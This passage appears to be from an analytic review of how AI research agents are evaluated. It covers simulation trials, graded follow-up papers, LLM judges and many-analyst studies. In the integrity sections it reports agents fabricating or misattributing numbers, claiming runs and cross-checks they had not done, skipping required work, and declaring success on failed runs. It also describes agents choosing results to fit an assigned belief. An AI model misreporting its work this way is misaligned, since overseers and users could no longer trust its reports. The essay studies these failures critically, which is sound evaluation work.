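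The silent-failure rates have a similar problem. Yang says that 8 of the 134 cases passed the pre-run checks but gave wrong answers. But the supplement lists ten such cases among the adversarial inputs alone, and the audit also flagged the simulation of a barely compressible material. At least 11 cases therefore got past the earlier checks, which is 8% of the 134 instead of 6%.

Even if the final count of two silent failures in 134 cases is right, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.2% to 5.3%. The interval is also hard to interpret, because Yang chose 62 of the cases, including 50 meant to cause trouble, and a different mixture would have given a different rate. Yang accepts part of this criticism in the preprint, advising readers to treat 1.5% as a lower bound until someone has tested a way to detect bifurcations, and estimating that reliable statistics would need 100 to 200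 test problems near bifurcations.

The figures for vague requests are also hard to reconcile. In the main text, Yang says the Plan Agent wrote incorrect equations for 4 of the 20. The supplement lists 10 that needed a redesign and 2 that needed a person's help. Some of those specifications may have been incomplete rather than wrong, but the agent evidently had trouble with more than 4.

Several averages do not match the rows they summarise:

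| Result | Average or total in the preprint | Recalculated from its rows |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic test, system | 25.8 dB | 26.1 dB |
| Seismic test, expert | 27.3 dB | 27.5 dB |
| Ignition delay error, system | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Error in the timing of COVID-19 peaks, system | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| Development problems solved by Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

These differences are small, and some make the system look worse than it was, but they suggest that the summary figures did not come directly from the final tables.

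Two other contradictions concern the version without the Judge. In one table, it never produced an error bound on the 12 development problems, but in another it produced bounds on 6.8 of them on average. Yang also counts its CT reconstruction as correct in a table, while a figure shows it as badly wrong. The 64 and 38 can still be compared as counts of correct answers, but readers would need the archived logs to find out what the 38 were.

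For COVID-19, the system was supposed to predict the timing of peaks in eight US counties to within 10%. It missed that target, while an expert's model met it with an average error of 8.9%. Yang attributes the miss to the type of epidemic model, which could not represent when governments intervened, and left the result out of the main text for that reason. This explanation is plausible, but choosing a suitable model is part of a scientist's job, and a user would have received a forecast that missed the target despite passing all the quality checks.

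### Published standards for expert baselines

The trial's reporting is not especially poor by the usual standards of AI evaluation. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human participants. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three reports from leading AI developers with the STREAM reporting standard and found noticeable differences. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

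The questions about human baselines in *STREAM (ChemBio)* work just as well for simulations.

| What the standard asks for | What Yang reports |
|---|---|
| Number of people | 12, with one person's answer per task |
| Qualifications | Scientists from 12 institutions who had solved the problems themselves |
| Recruitment | Not explained in the protocol |
| Resources and conditions | Specialist tools from each field, with no common time limit |
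| Performance | The system's quality as a percentage of the expert's, and setup times from memory |

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with people, recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. The trial's comparison was unequal in both directions. The experts had days to work, their preferred software and full knowledge of what they wanted to find out, while the system had a plain-language request, which in two cases was too ambiguous for it to use. But the time comparison gave the system an advantage, because the experts' time includes any false starts they remembered and the system's 11 minutes leaves out any time a scientist would spend checking the answer.

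Yang's trial had only one expert per task, so it cannot show whether a result at 94% of the baseline is worse than what another competent specialist would produce. *TasteVal* had a more careful baseline, with at least two specialists for each task. The evaluators paid each specialist to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short review before seeing the task.

*TasteVal* also includes a naive baseline, a deliberately weak submission that any serious attempt should beat. A similar baseline in the 72-task trial would make its quality percentages much easier to interpret. Suppose a crude CT method scored 28 decibels. The expert's 32.1 would then be 4.1 above the baseline and the system's 31.7 would be 3.7 above it. The system would have achieved 90% of the expert's improvement, even though its raw score is 99% of the expert's.

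### A stronger trial

A better trial could spread the same number of tasks over more people. If 36 scientists sent two problems each, a correlation of 0.2 between tasks from the same scientist would leave the equivalent of 60 independent tasks instead of 36. The organisers should ask for some unpublished results, so that the answers cannot be in a model's training data.

A second specialist would solve each problem from the same written request as the system, and would be timed and given a time limit. This would replace remembered times with measured ones and show how much two experts differ. It would also reveal which requests were ambiguous, because the two experts would interpret them differently.

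The system would then run under three conditions: with the Judge, without it but with the same number of attempts, and with a numerical analyst doing the Judge's checks by hand. A coordinator would put all the answers into the same format, and specialists who had not worked on the problem would grade them without knowing where each came from.

The organisers should also record every error bound and compare it with the actual error. Yang's outcome table shows how many tasks received a bound, but not how often the bounds held. A bound that fails on even a few tasks is only an estimate, and one that is a hundred times larger than the error is little help in deciding whether to trust a result.

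Measuring silent failures would take a larger study. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1% of its answers are silently wrong, a system would have to complete about 300 tasks without a silent failure, and more if several tasks came from the same scientist.

An outside group could start with the existing tasks, which would be cheaper than creating new ones. Yang says that the archive includes all 72 specifications, the expert baselines and the logs. The group could check the grading, estimate the correlation within each scientist's tasks, and run the same problems with and without the Judge on a current model. Models trained since the preprint appeared in March 2026 may have the archived answers in their training data, so a large improvement in their scores would be hard to interpret.

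## Open research graded against conditions set by scientists

An open research question has no reference solution, so a scientist sets the conditions for an acceptable attempt in advance. These can include which method the attempt must beat, how many repeated runs it needs and which records must support its numbers.

A paper fails by the scientist's own standard if it breaks any of the conditions, but it could meet them all and still reach a wrong conclusion. Unlike a reference solution, which proves that somebody solved the problem, a list of conditions doesn't show that anyone can meet them.

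### Fifteen directions for new research

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Sandia, proposed the research directions for these follow-ups from their own work. As far as they knew, nobody had published on these directions, and they thought a good attempt would merit publication. One direction is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a way of choosing measurements that reconstructs a function faster than two existing methods. About half the directions, including the one on noise, are exploratory, meaning the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

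Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification. The specification listed what had to stay fixed, what the agent could change, which files to submit and every condition the graders would apply. The agents had internet access and no time limit, and on six of the papers they could use eight high-end graphics processors. Because agents often stopped early, the researchers restarted them for up to five rounds so that the agents could review and improve their work.

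The scientists described each direction and their criteria in a few sentences. Claude Opus 5 expanded each description into a draft, which the scientists edited line by line, making 112 changes across the drafts. One draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version requires an improvement on at least four of the five, and defines an improvement as reaching the older methods' accuracy with at most half the measurements. Another draft condition accepted motivation for a new method only from one narrow literature, and the scientist widened it to include physics, chemistry and applied mathematics.

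These edits suggest that the scientists read the drafts closely. Still, any unreasonable condition that the language model added and the scientists missed would count against every agent. The conditions also reflect the standards of the scientist who proposed the direction, and another specialist might have set different ones.

### Integrity, completeness and sufficiency

The conditions for each paper form three groups, which Lee and colleagues use as gates. A paper passes a gate only if it meets every condition in that group.

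| Gate | What it tests | Papers that passed, out of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Whether the paper honestly describes the work, for example whether its numbers match the logs | 21 |
| Completeness | Whether the agent submitted everything the specification required | 1 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the work meets the scientist's conditions for success | 0 |

Of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check, GPT-6 Astra wrote 11, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The other six agents had none. Astra also wrote the only complete submission.

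*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of the same submissions, gives examples of the integrity failures. In 90 papers, the description did not match the code. One agent described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. In 85 papers, a number contradicted the agent's own records. One agent reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs show 320. In 68 papers, the agent claimed work it had not done, such as reporting ten repeated runs when it had done only nine.

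Some false claims were bolder. In the study of quantum noise, for example, GLM-5.3 recorded that it had completed and cross-checked all four reference runs while the first, which later failed, was still running.

Other defects were less common. Agents used held-out test data during development in 23 papers, drew misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21, and misreported the results of the older method in 15. Only two papers presented a result as computed when the agent had typed it into the code.

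The integrity gate treats these defects the same, though some are more serious than others. Doing nine runs instead of ten will rarely change a conclusion, but a missing term in a simulation easily could.

128 submissions failed the completeness check because files were missing or inadequate, such as a dated plan written before the experiments or a training log for each run. Many published papers would probably fail this check too. But agents also skipped required work. The specification for an image-processing study called for 64 filters, but GLM-5.3 used 16. It also used fewer and smaller images than specified, because it predicted that the full experiment would take too long, although there was no deadline.

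Agents missed the scientific targets in 83 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had to find a better way to describe an atom's surroundings when predicting energies and forces. Its method beat the older one on one split of the data but did worse when fitted to the full set and on all three additional metals. The agent acknowledged this and wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too soon, but a human scientist might have done the same, since the idea may not work.

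Nobody has carried out any of the 15 directions, so there is no expert baseline. If some of the targets are impossible to meet, even excellent agents would fail. Passing the integrity gate doesn't depend on meeting the targets, because an author can describe a failed experiment honestly. The 114 integrity failures are therefore stronger evidence against the agents than the overall score of zero.

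DeepSeek V4 Pro ran for a median of 19.5 hours per paper and GPT-6 Astra for 1.3. Lee and colleagues found no meaningful link between running time and the share of conditions met when they compared papers by the same agent. They also read 64 of the transcripts and found that in 58 the agent had relied on checks that were too lenient, much like the agents in the finite element study.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong claims

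Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the numbers that contradict the agents' records are usually real results that the agents attached to the wrong claims, rather than inventions. The table shows some of their examples.

| What the agent reported | Where the number appears in its files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The fidelity of the baseline |
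| An average error over three runs | The error of a single run |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A log entry recording a time of 1.57 seconds |

They checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the right source, 47 appeared only in a wrong one, and 6 did not appear in the files. Wrong-source cases were thus 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%), or 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers.

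The weighted results also imply that a quarter to a third of all reported numbers lacked support, and that roughly one in four or five was misattributed. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they are high enough that a reader should not rely on any single number without tracing it to its source.

The argument that agents rarely invented numbers has a problem. To test their method, Alfaqeeh and colleagues made reported numbers wrong by shifting them seven units in the last decimal place. About 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files. The files contain so many values that an invented number would usually match one by chance and then look misattributed rather than invented. The 1.57 in the table could easily be such a match.

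The type of source is better evidence, because a baseline's score in place of the new method's, or a standard deviation in place of an average, looks very much like a copying mistake. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found only a few matches with unrelated lines such as timers. Misattribution is probably the main explanation, but the 81% figure is less certain than it appears.

Searching the result files for a reported number is a poor check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. It certifies a number only if the labels match well enough and the decoys do worse. Of the 85 numbers it certified in the hand-checked sample, 78 (92%) came from the right source. But in a sample set aside for the final test, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify were also correctly sourced, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence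 of an error.

A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. It would be better to prevent these mistakes by having the agent's software insert numbers into the paper directly from labelled result files.

### The best-scoring agent was also the grader

The LLM judge in Lee and colleagues' study was GPT-6 Astra, which also wrote the best-scoring papers. Language models sometimes favour their own writing, so Astra's lead may not be real.

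To compare the LLM judge with the scientists, Lee and colleagues gave each original paper's author three of the follow-ups, without naming the agents. They then checked whether the conditions covered the scientist's criticisms and whether the LLM judge agreed with those criticisms.

| Question for the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the conditions | LLM judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
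| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is it near the standard of your own paper? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The LLM judge was weakest on questions of scientific quality. In one case, it praised a paper for comparing its method with many earlier ones, but the scientist had objected that the comparisons did not explain the reasons for the new method's design.

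Because the comparison starts from criticisms, an LLM judge that rejected everything would also get the perfect agreement in the first row. The study shows that Astra catches most of what a scientist objects to, but not how often it rejects work that a scientist would accept.

The comparison also leaves the integrity gate largely untested. The scientists were asked about the papers' goals, weaknesses and quality, but most integrity conditions require checking the paper against its code and logs. The comparison cannot show whether Astra favours its own work either, because the three follow-ups came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

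Astra's verdicts were fairly stable, though an LLM judge can be consistently wrong. Lee and colleagues had it grade every submission four times and counted a condition as met only if Astra judged it met at least three times. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the integrity verdict changed between repeats for 11 of the 135 submissions. In a separate test on 52 submissions, Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

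Changing the LLM judge made a much larger difference. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions on integrity, and it passed 12, whereas Astra had passed 6. The two models agreed on 22 of the 30. No human reviewers have settled the disagreements, so it is unclear which model was more accurate. The total of 21 passes out of 135 therefore depends partly on the choice of LLM judge.

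Astra's lead seems more secure. Claude Opus 5.5 graded every agent more leniently than Astra did, especially those from its own developer, Anthropic, although that difference could be chance. It still found the fewest integrity problems in papers by the two OpenAI agents, Astra and Sol.

The number-checking program, which contains no language model, gave similar results. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63% in Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other agents. It could check only four of Astra's papers, so the 76% is a rough figure.

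Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the integrity conditions when Astra graded it, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers, about the same as for the weaker agents. The LLM judge applies only two or three conditions about numbers to each paper, so an agent can do well by getting the most prominent numbers right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that this happened with Opus 5.5, but they would need to check more of its papers by hand to be sure.

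### How one missed condition fails a paper

As with the steps of a SciCode problem, small chances of failure add up when a paper has to meet every condition. The published verdicts average about 18 integrity conditions per paper. Astra met 97.8% of them, which would give it a 67% chance of meeting all 18 if the outcomes were independent. It passed the gate on 73% of its papers.

GPT-5.6 Sol met 88.7% of the conditions. The same calculation gives a pass rate of 12%, but Sol passed on 40% of the papers. Its failures must have been concentrated in some papers, leaving more of the others without any.

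Completeness and sufficiency add about 60 conditions per paper. An agent would need to meet each one about 98.9% of the time to have an even chance of meeting them all. Astra met 84% of the conditions. Even an agent that met 95% would pass fewer than one paper in 20 by this calculation, so an agent that scores zero could be very poor or fairly good.

Lee and colleagues also report how many papers meet at least 90% of the conditions in each group. Under this looser rule, Astra passes the integrity gate on 13 papers instead of 11, Sol on nine instead of six, and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine instead of four. The other six agents still pass on none, so the strict rule alone does not explain their failure. The total number of passes for sufficiency rises from zero to 12 of the 135 papers.

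The looser rule also has a weakness, because a paper could meet 90% of the conditions and miss the most important one. The scientists could improve the score by separating essential conditions from minor ones when they write them.

The strict rule also makes the grading less stable, because when a paper has to meet every condition, one changed answer can reverse the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than Astra on individual conditions but less consistent on whole papers.

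*FrontierChallenge* (2026) shows a similar gap between partial and complete success on tasks with a specified workflow. Agents worked through 97 tasks in fields such as quantum chemistry and electrochemistry, starting from supplied data and finishing with code, tables, figures and a report. Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100, but agents fully completed only 3.1% to 20.6% of the tasks. According to Sina's *AI科学家会撒谎吗* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, the best average in electrochemistry and environmental science was 94.9, yet no agent fully completed any task in those fields.

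The agents' closing messages were little help in telling success from failure. In Claude Code, the agent claimed to have finished in 75.5% of unsuccessful runs and, according to Sina, in 90.1% of successful ones. Such a claim therefore multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.2.

The benchmark has two possible sources of bias. Its creators also developed one of the systems it tests, as *Apodex 1.1* (2026) shows, though that system completed only 12.4% of the tasks. The LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also tested as an agent and tied for the best completion rate. According to Sina, 97% of failed submissions in materials characterisation failed because of defects this judge identified. The share was 43% in quantum chemistry, where a program can check more of the answers directly.

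### Scientists rating one statement at a time

Scientists can read a finished report and check whether its statements are true, instead of writing conditions in advance. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test a system that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes reports on its findings.

Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for them. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. This test is demanding because a flaw in the original code cannot carry over into the check.

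| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretations were the least reliable, although there were only 19 of them and the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. The scientists also found that it made claims that were too strong.

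A study of cooling in mouse brains shows how a correct calculation can lead to an overconfident interpretation. Kosmos analysed data that a human team had studied but not yet published, and its estimates for the 15 main chemicals were almost identical to the team's. It then ruled out one way the brain might have produced some of these chemicals. The data could not settle that question, because they recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

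An accuracy of 79.4% and a score of zero papers out of 135 aren't directly comparable, because they come from very different scoring rules. Kosmos makes about 25 claims in support of each discovery it reports. If each claim had an independent 79.4% chance of being right, all 25 would be right only about 0.3% of the time, so Kosmos would also score close to zero under an all-or-nothing rule.

The two studies also test for different problems, so a thorough audit would include both kinds of check. The scientists who checked Kosmos tested whether its statements were true, so a statement could pass even if the code behind it was wrong. The integrity conditions in *Into the Unknown* test whether a paper matches the work behind it, and they could miss a badly designed experiment whose numbers were reported accurately.

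Mitchener and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since many of them work for Edison Scientific, the company that developed Kosmos, and its staff supervised the study. They describe the raters as independent, but they chose the three reports themselves, calling them representative. They also let the scientists answer "unsure" at first. If a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers reworded it or added information and asked for a definite verdict. That is reasonable for a badly worded sentence, but it means the scientists judged some statements in a clearer form than an ordinary reader would have seen.

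## When many analysts work on the same data

The best-known many-analyst study (2018) had 29 teams analyse the same data, each in its own way, to find out whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). In a later study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

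If competent experts can differ this much, one expert's answer is just one of several reasonable answers. When an AI system is scored against a single expert, as in the 72-task trial, its score depends partly on which expert took part.

### Why competent analysts disagree

*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* points out that theories rarely specify exactly how to analyse data. In the immigration study, analysts had to decide for themselves which countries and survey years to include, whether to count everyone who had immigrated or only recent arrivals, and which other differences between countries to adjust for. Ten decisions with two defensible options each would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different analyses. Statisticians call this range of possible analyses the garden of forking paths.

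Some of the disagreement has other causes. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analyst study in epidemiology, reviews explanations for the earlier results. Sociologists who re-examined the soccer study found four different interpretations of its question, so some teams were probably answering different questions. Other researchers found that the soccer results were more similar among analysts whose peers had more confidence in them. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) trace some of the variation to three pitfalls they think analysts can avoid, in *One data set, many analysts*. A range of expert answers may therefore include some that are worse than others.

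### Claude reanalyses published studies

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) provides a human benchmark for how much results vary when different people analyse the same data. For each of 100 published studies, at least five people independently reanalysed the original data to test one claim. The organisers compared effect sizes using Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses produced a value within 0.05 of the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study. Most of the others found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

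Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on many of the same studies. Claude received the claim, the data and the article, but not the original code, and analysed each study five times from scratch. The researchers averaged the five effect sizes and took the majority conclusion. In the first version of their work, which covered 76 studies, Claude reached the original conclusion in 96% of cases, compared with 74% for people.

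That comparison favours Claude because it sets a vote of five runs against individual people. If five people each had an independent 74% chance of reaching the original conclusion, a majority of them would reach it 89% of the time. An expanded version of the work, covering 180 studies, gives results by study for both groups and shows a smaller gap.

| Agreement with the original study | Claude, where people also reanalysed the data | People, same studies | Claude, all studies |
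|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% | 80% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% | 24% |

The last column leaves out 11 studies for which Claude produced no usable effect size. The figures imply that Claude did much worse on the roughly 87 studies that people had not reanalysed, reaching the original conclusion about two-thirds of the time and recovering the effect size in only about 9% of cases. It's unclear why, though for some of the 180 studies the original data were unavailable and Claude had to use replication data.

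An analysis can also agree with a published result and still be wrong, because the published result may itself be wrong. Claude's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts' (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none). Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that their setup may have led Claude to a narrower set of choices, closer to the original analysis, while the human reanalysts were free to choose their own approaches. They told Claude not to copy any reported statistic and found no sign of copying when they inspected its reasoning. But Claude had read the article, and an analyst who knows the published number may stop looking for problems once the result comes close to it.

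### Do agents vary less than people?

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each one 20 times. They compared the results with those of 20 teams picked at random from the original 73.

Claude Code produced an average of 53 regressions per run and Codex 18, while the human teams averaged 16. To compare methods, the researchers listed 174 possible choices and calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of regressions, which is the number of choices the two share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two regressions each involve ten choices and share six, their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43.

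| Pairs of regressions | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Codex and Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 0.55 |
| Human and human | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code and Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Codex and human | 0.45 |
| Claude Code and human | 0.38 |

By this measure, Claude Code varied about as much as people did, and Codex clearly varied less. Alizadeh and colleagues' claim that Codex matches the methodological diversity of people is truer of the number of regressions than of their content. The two agents, which come from rival companies, also resembled each other more than two human analyses typically did.

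A fixed list of choices can miss some of the variation. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analysts' work did not fit the standard categories.

The agents' conclusions were close to the human ones. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. The two agents' average estimates were also almost identical. But nobody knows the true effect, so this agreement can't show that the agents were accurate. Some of it clearly comes from shared habits. For example, only 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs included Eastern Europe, while 25% of human teams did. If leaving out those countries distorts the answer, it will distort nearly every run in the same way.

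The results were similar for the soccer data. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), 86% of agent analyses and 76% of human ones concluded that darker-skinned players receive more red cards. The human conclusions were spread fairly evenly from weak to strong, while the agents' clustered tightly around either a moderate yes or a weak no.

### A market study with 150 agents

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao modelled a test on a finance study in which 164 human teams examined six hypotheses about market quality. The human study took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work. Gao and Xiao used 150 Claude Code agents to study ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Their test ran for about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

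One hypothesis was about trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be true if the price per share goes up. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation between the agents' answers.

The same hypothesis shows that agents can agree closely just because they made the same choice. The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the estimates, was 10.7 percentage points wide for the Claude agents. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 Codex agents, it was only 1.7 points wide, because 34 of the 35 defined volume by counting shares. A tester who saw only the Codex results might mistake this agreement for a precise measurement.

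Overall, the agents tried fewer approaches than people. All 150 estimated a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams calculated relative changes. This may be partly because the instructions asked for an average change per year. The agents' choice of method also depended on the language model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet used autocorrelation (how far one price change predicts the next), while every agent running Opus used the variance ratio.

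Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on each report. In response, 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but their answers remained as spread out as before. Next, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. This shrank the spread by 80% to 99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, largely because they copied what they had read. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agents that have seen one another's work therefore aren't independent checks.

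### How an assigned belief changes the answer

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions: immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent's instructions contained a short paragraph stating its belief, followed by a request to analyse the data rigorously. There were 20 agents for each of the eight beliefs. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

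On immigration, the estimates from agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas differed by an average of 0.020, or 2 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the share of immigrants. Among 42 human teams with known views on immigration, the gap was 0.028. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years to remove any real link with welfare support. A gap of 0.008 remained, which must have come from the agents' choices.

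In the logs, the two sides had nearly the same results after the first round. They then tried increasingly different models, and at the end each agent tended to report a model that suited its belief. For example, two agents with opposite personas found nearly the same negative effect early on. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, but the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

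Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents an anti-immigration belief, but it made no detectable difference to the estimates. This may be compatible with Miao and colleagues' result. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the regressions in a run, so they would miss an effect that comes from choosing which one to report. They also compared the anti-immigration persona with a neutral prompt, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposing personas, and the two studies used different models.

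A direct instruction had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex's count rose from 3 to 5. Claude Code's regressions changed only slightly, but it often stopped applying a rule for what would count as support. Ten of its 20 original conclusions cited a rule fixed in advance, compared with only 2 under the new instruction. Checking the numbers alone would have missed this change in how the agent drew conclusions from them.

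### What the reviewers agreed on

To test whether reviewers would object to the agents' analyses, Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read a structured summary of each one and look for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Another AI agent had already checked the analyses and repaired some of the statistics, so this is not the pass rate for the agents' original work.

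People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers did not know which persona had produced an analysis, or that an AI had done so. On average they passed 69%, and 31 of the 40 analyses (78%) got a pass from at least two of their three reviewers.

The reviewers often disagreed about which analyses to pass. Miao and colleagues measured their agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance:

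AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For pass-or-fail ratings, AC1 uses a chance agreement of 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of passes. Here *p* is 0.69, so chance agreement is 0.43, and the reported AC1 of 0.30 implies that two reviewers gave the same rating about 60% of the time.

If each reviewer had instead passed 69% of the analyses at random, two reviewers would agree 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). Cohen's kappa, a more common statistic, uses this figure as its chance agreement and would be only about 0.06 for the actual ratings. Miao and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the ratings are the same. That is a good reason when 95% of ratings are passes, but a weaker one at 69%.

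The majority votes are also close to what random approval would produce. If three reviewers each approved 69% of the analyses at random, at least two of them would approve an analysis 77% of the time, and Miao and colleagues observed 78%. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, but a reviewer that approved every analysis would have agreed on 31.

Approval by two out of three experts is weak evidence that an analysis is sound if a different panel might well have rejected it. The reviewers' disagreement doesn't mean the analyses were bad, though. They saw only summaries, and might have agreed more if they had also had the code and data.

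### Scoring one estimate in two ways

Here is a made-up example of what a range of expert answers adds. An AI agent estimates the effect of a teaching method at *d* = 0.18, and an expert who analysed the same data got 0.30. If the agent's estimate must be within 0.05 of the expert's, the agent fails.

Suppose that nine more experts analyse the data, and the ten estimates are 0.05, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30 and 0.38. The agent is within 0.05 of four of them, so it had a 40% chance of passing against an expert chosen at random. The experts would have done worse against one another, because only 12 of the 45 possible pairs of estimates (27%) are within 0.05 of each other.

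The *m*-value, which Miao and colleagues propose, measures how unusual an estimate is within such a range:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the estimate) and (share at or above it)

Four of the ten experts' estimates are at or below 0.18 and six are above, so *m* = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the agent's estimate is quite ordinary. An estimate of 0.60 would be above all ten and give *m* = 0, which would be a good reason to look for a mistake.

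However, a typical estimate can still be wrong. A coding error halved the agent's result, which might otherwise have been 0.36. The halved value fits the experts' answers better than the correct one would have, so someone still has to check the code for definite mistakes.

Since hiring ten experts is expensive, Miao and colleagues used AI agents to generate a range of estimates. For the immigration question, they collected 4,392 analyses that had passed AI review. The range containing the middle 95% of the estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the data but not for the analyst's choices, which mattered more here.

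They then placed the human teams' results in this range, and 13.5% had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people had chosen their analyses the way the agents did. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign that people report results selectively. But about 20% of the human analyses used types of statistical model the agents never tried, and Gao and Xiao also found that agents missed an approach most human teams used. Some human results may therefore look extreme only because the agents tried too few kinds of analysis.

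### Why a reproduction misses the published number

When an agent's answer differs from a published one, the agent may not be at fault. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, looked for the causes of such differences. They had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduce 20 papers based on SEER, a large US cancer registry. The agent had the papers and the available data but had to write its own code. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 separate claims, where a numerical result counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. Another 3.5% were within 10%, and the agent failed to reproduce the remaining 420.

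| Cause of the failure | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or changed data | 251 | 59.8% |
| Error by the agent | 48 | 11.4% |
| Paper did not fully specify the analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Cause unclear | 26 | 6.2% |
| Suspected error in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 4.8% |

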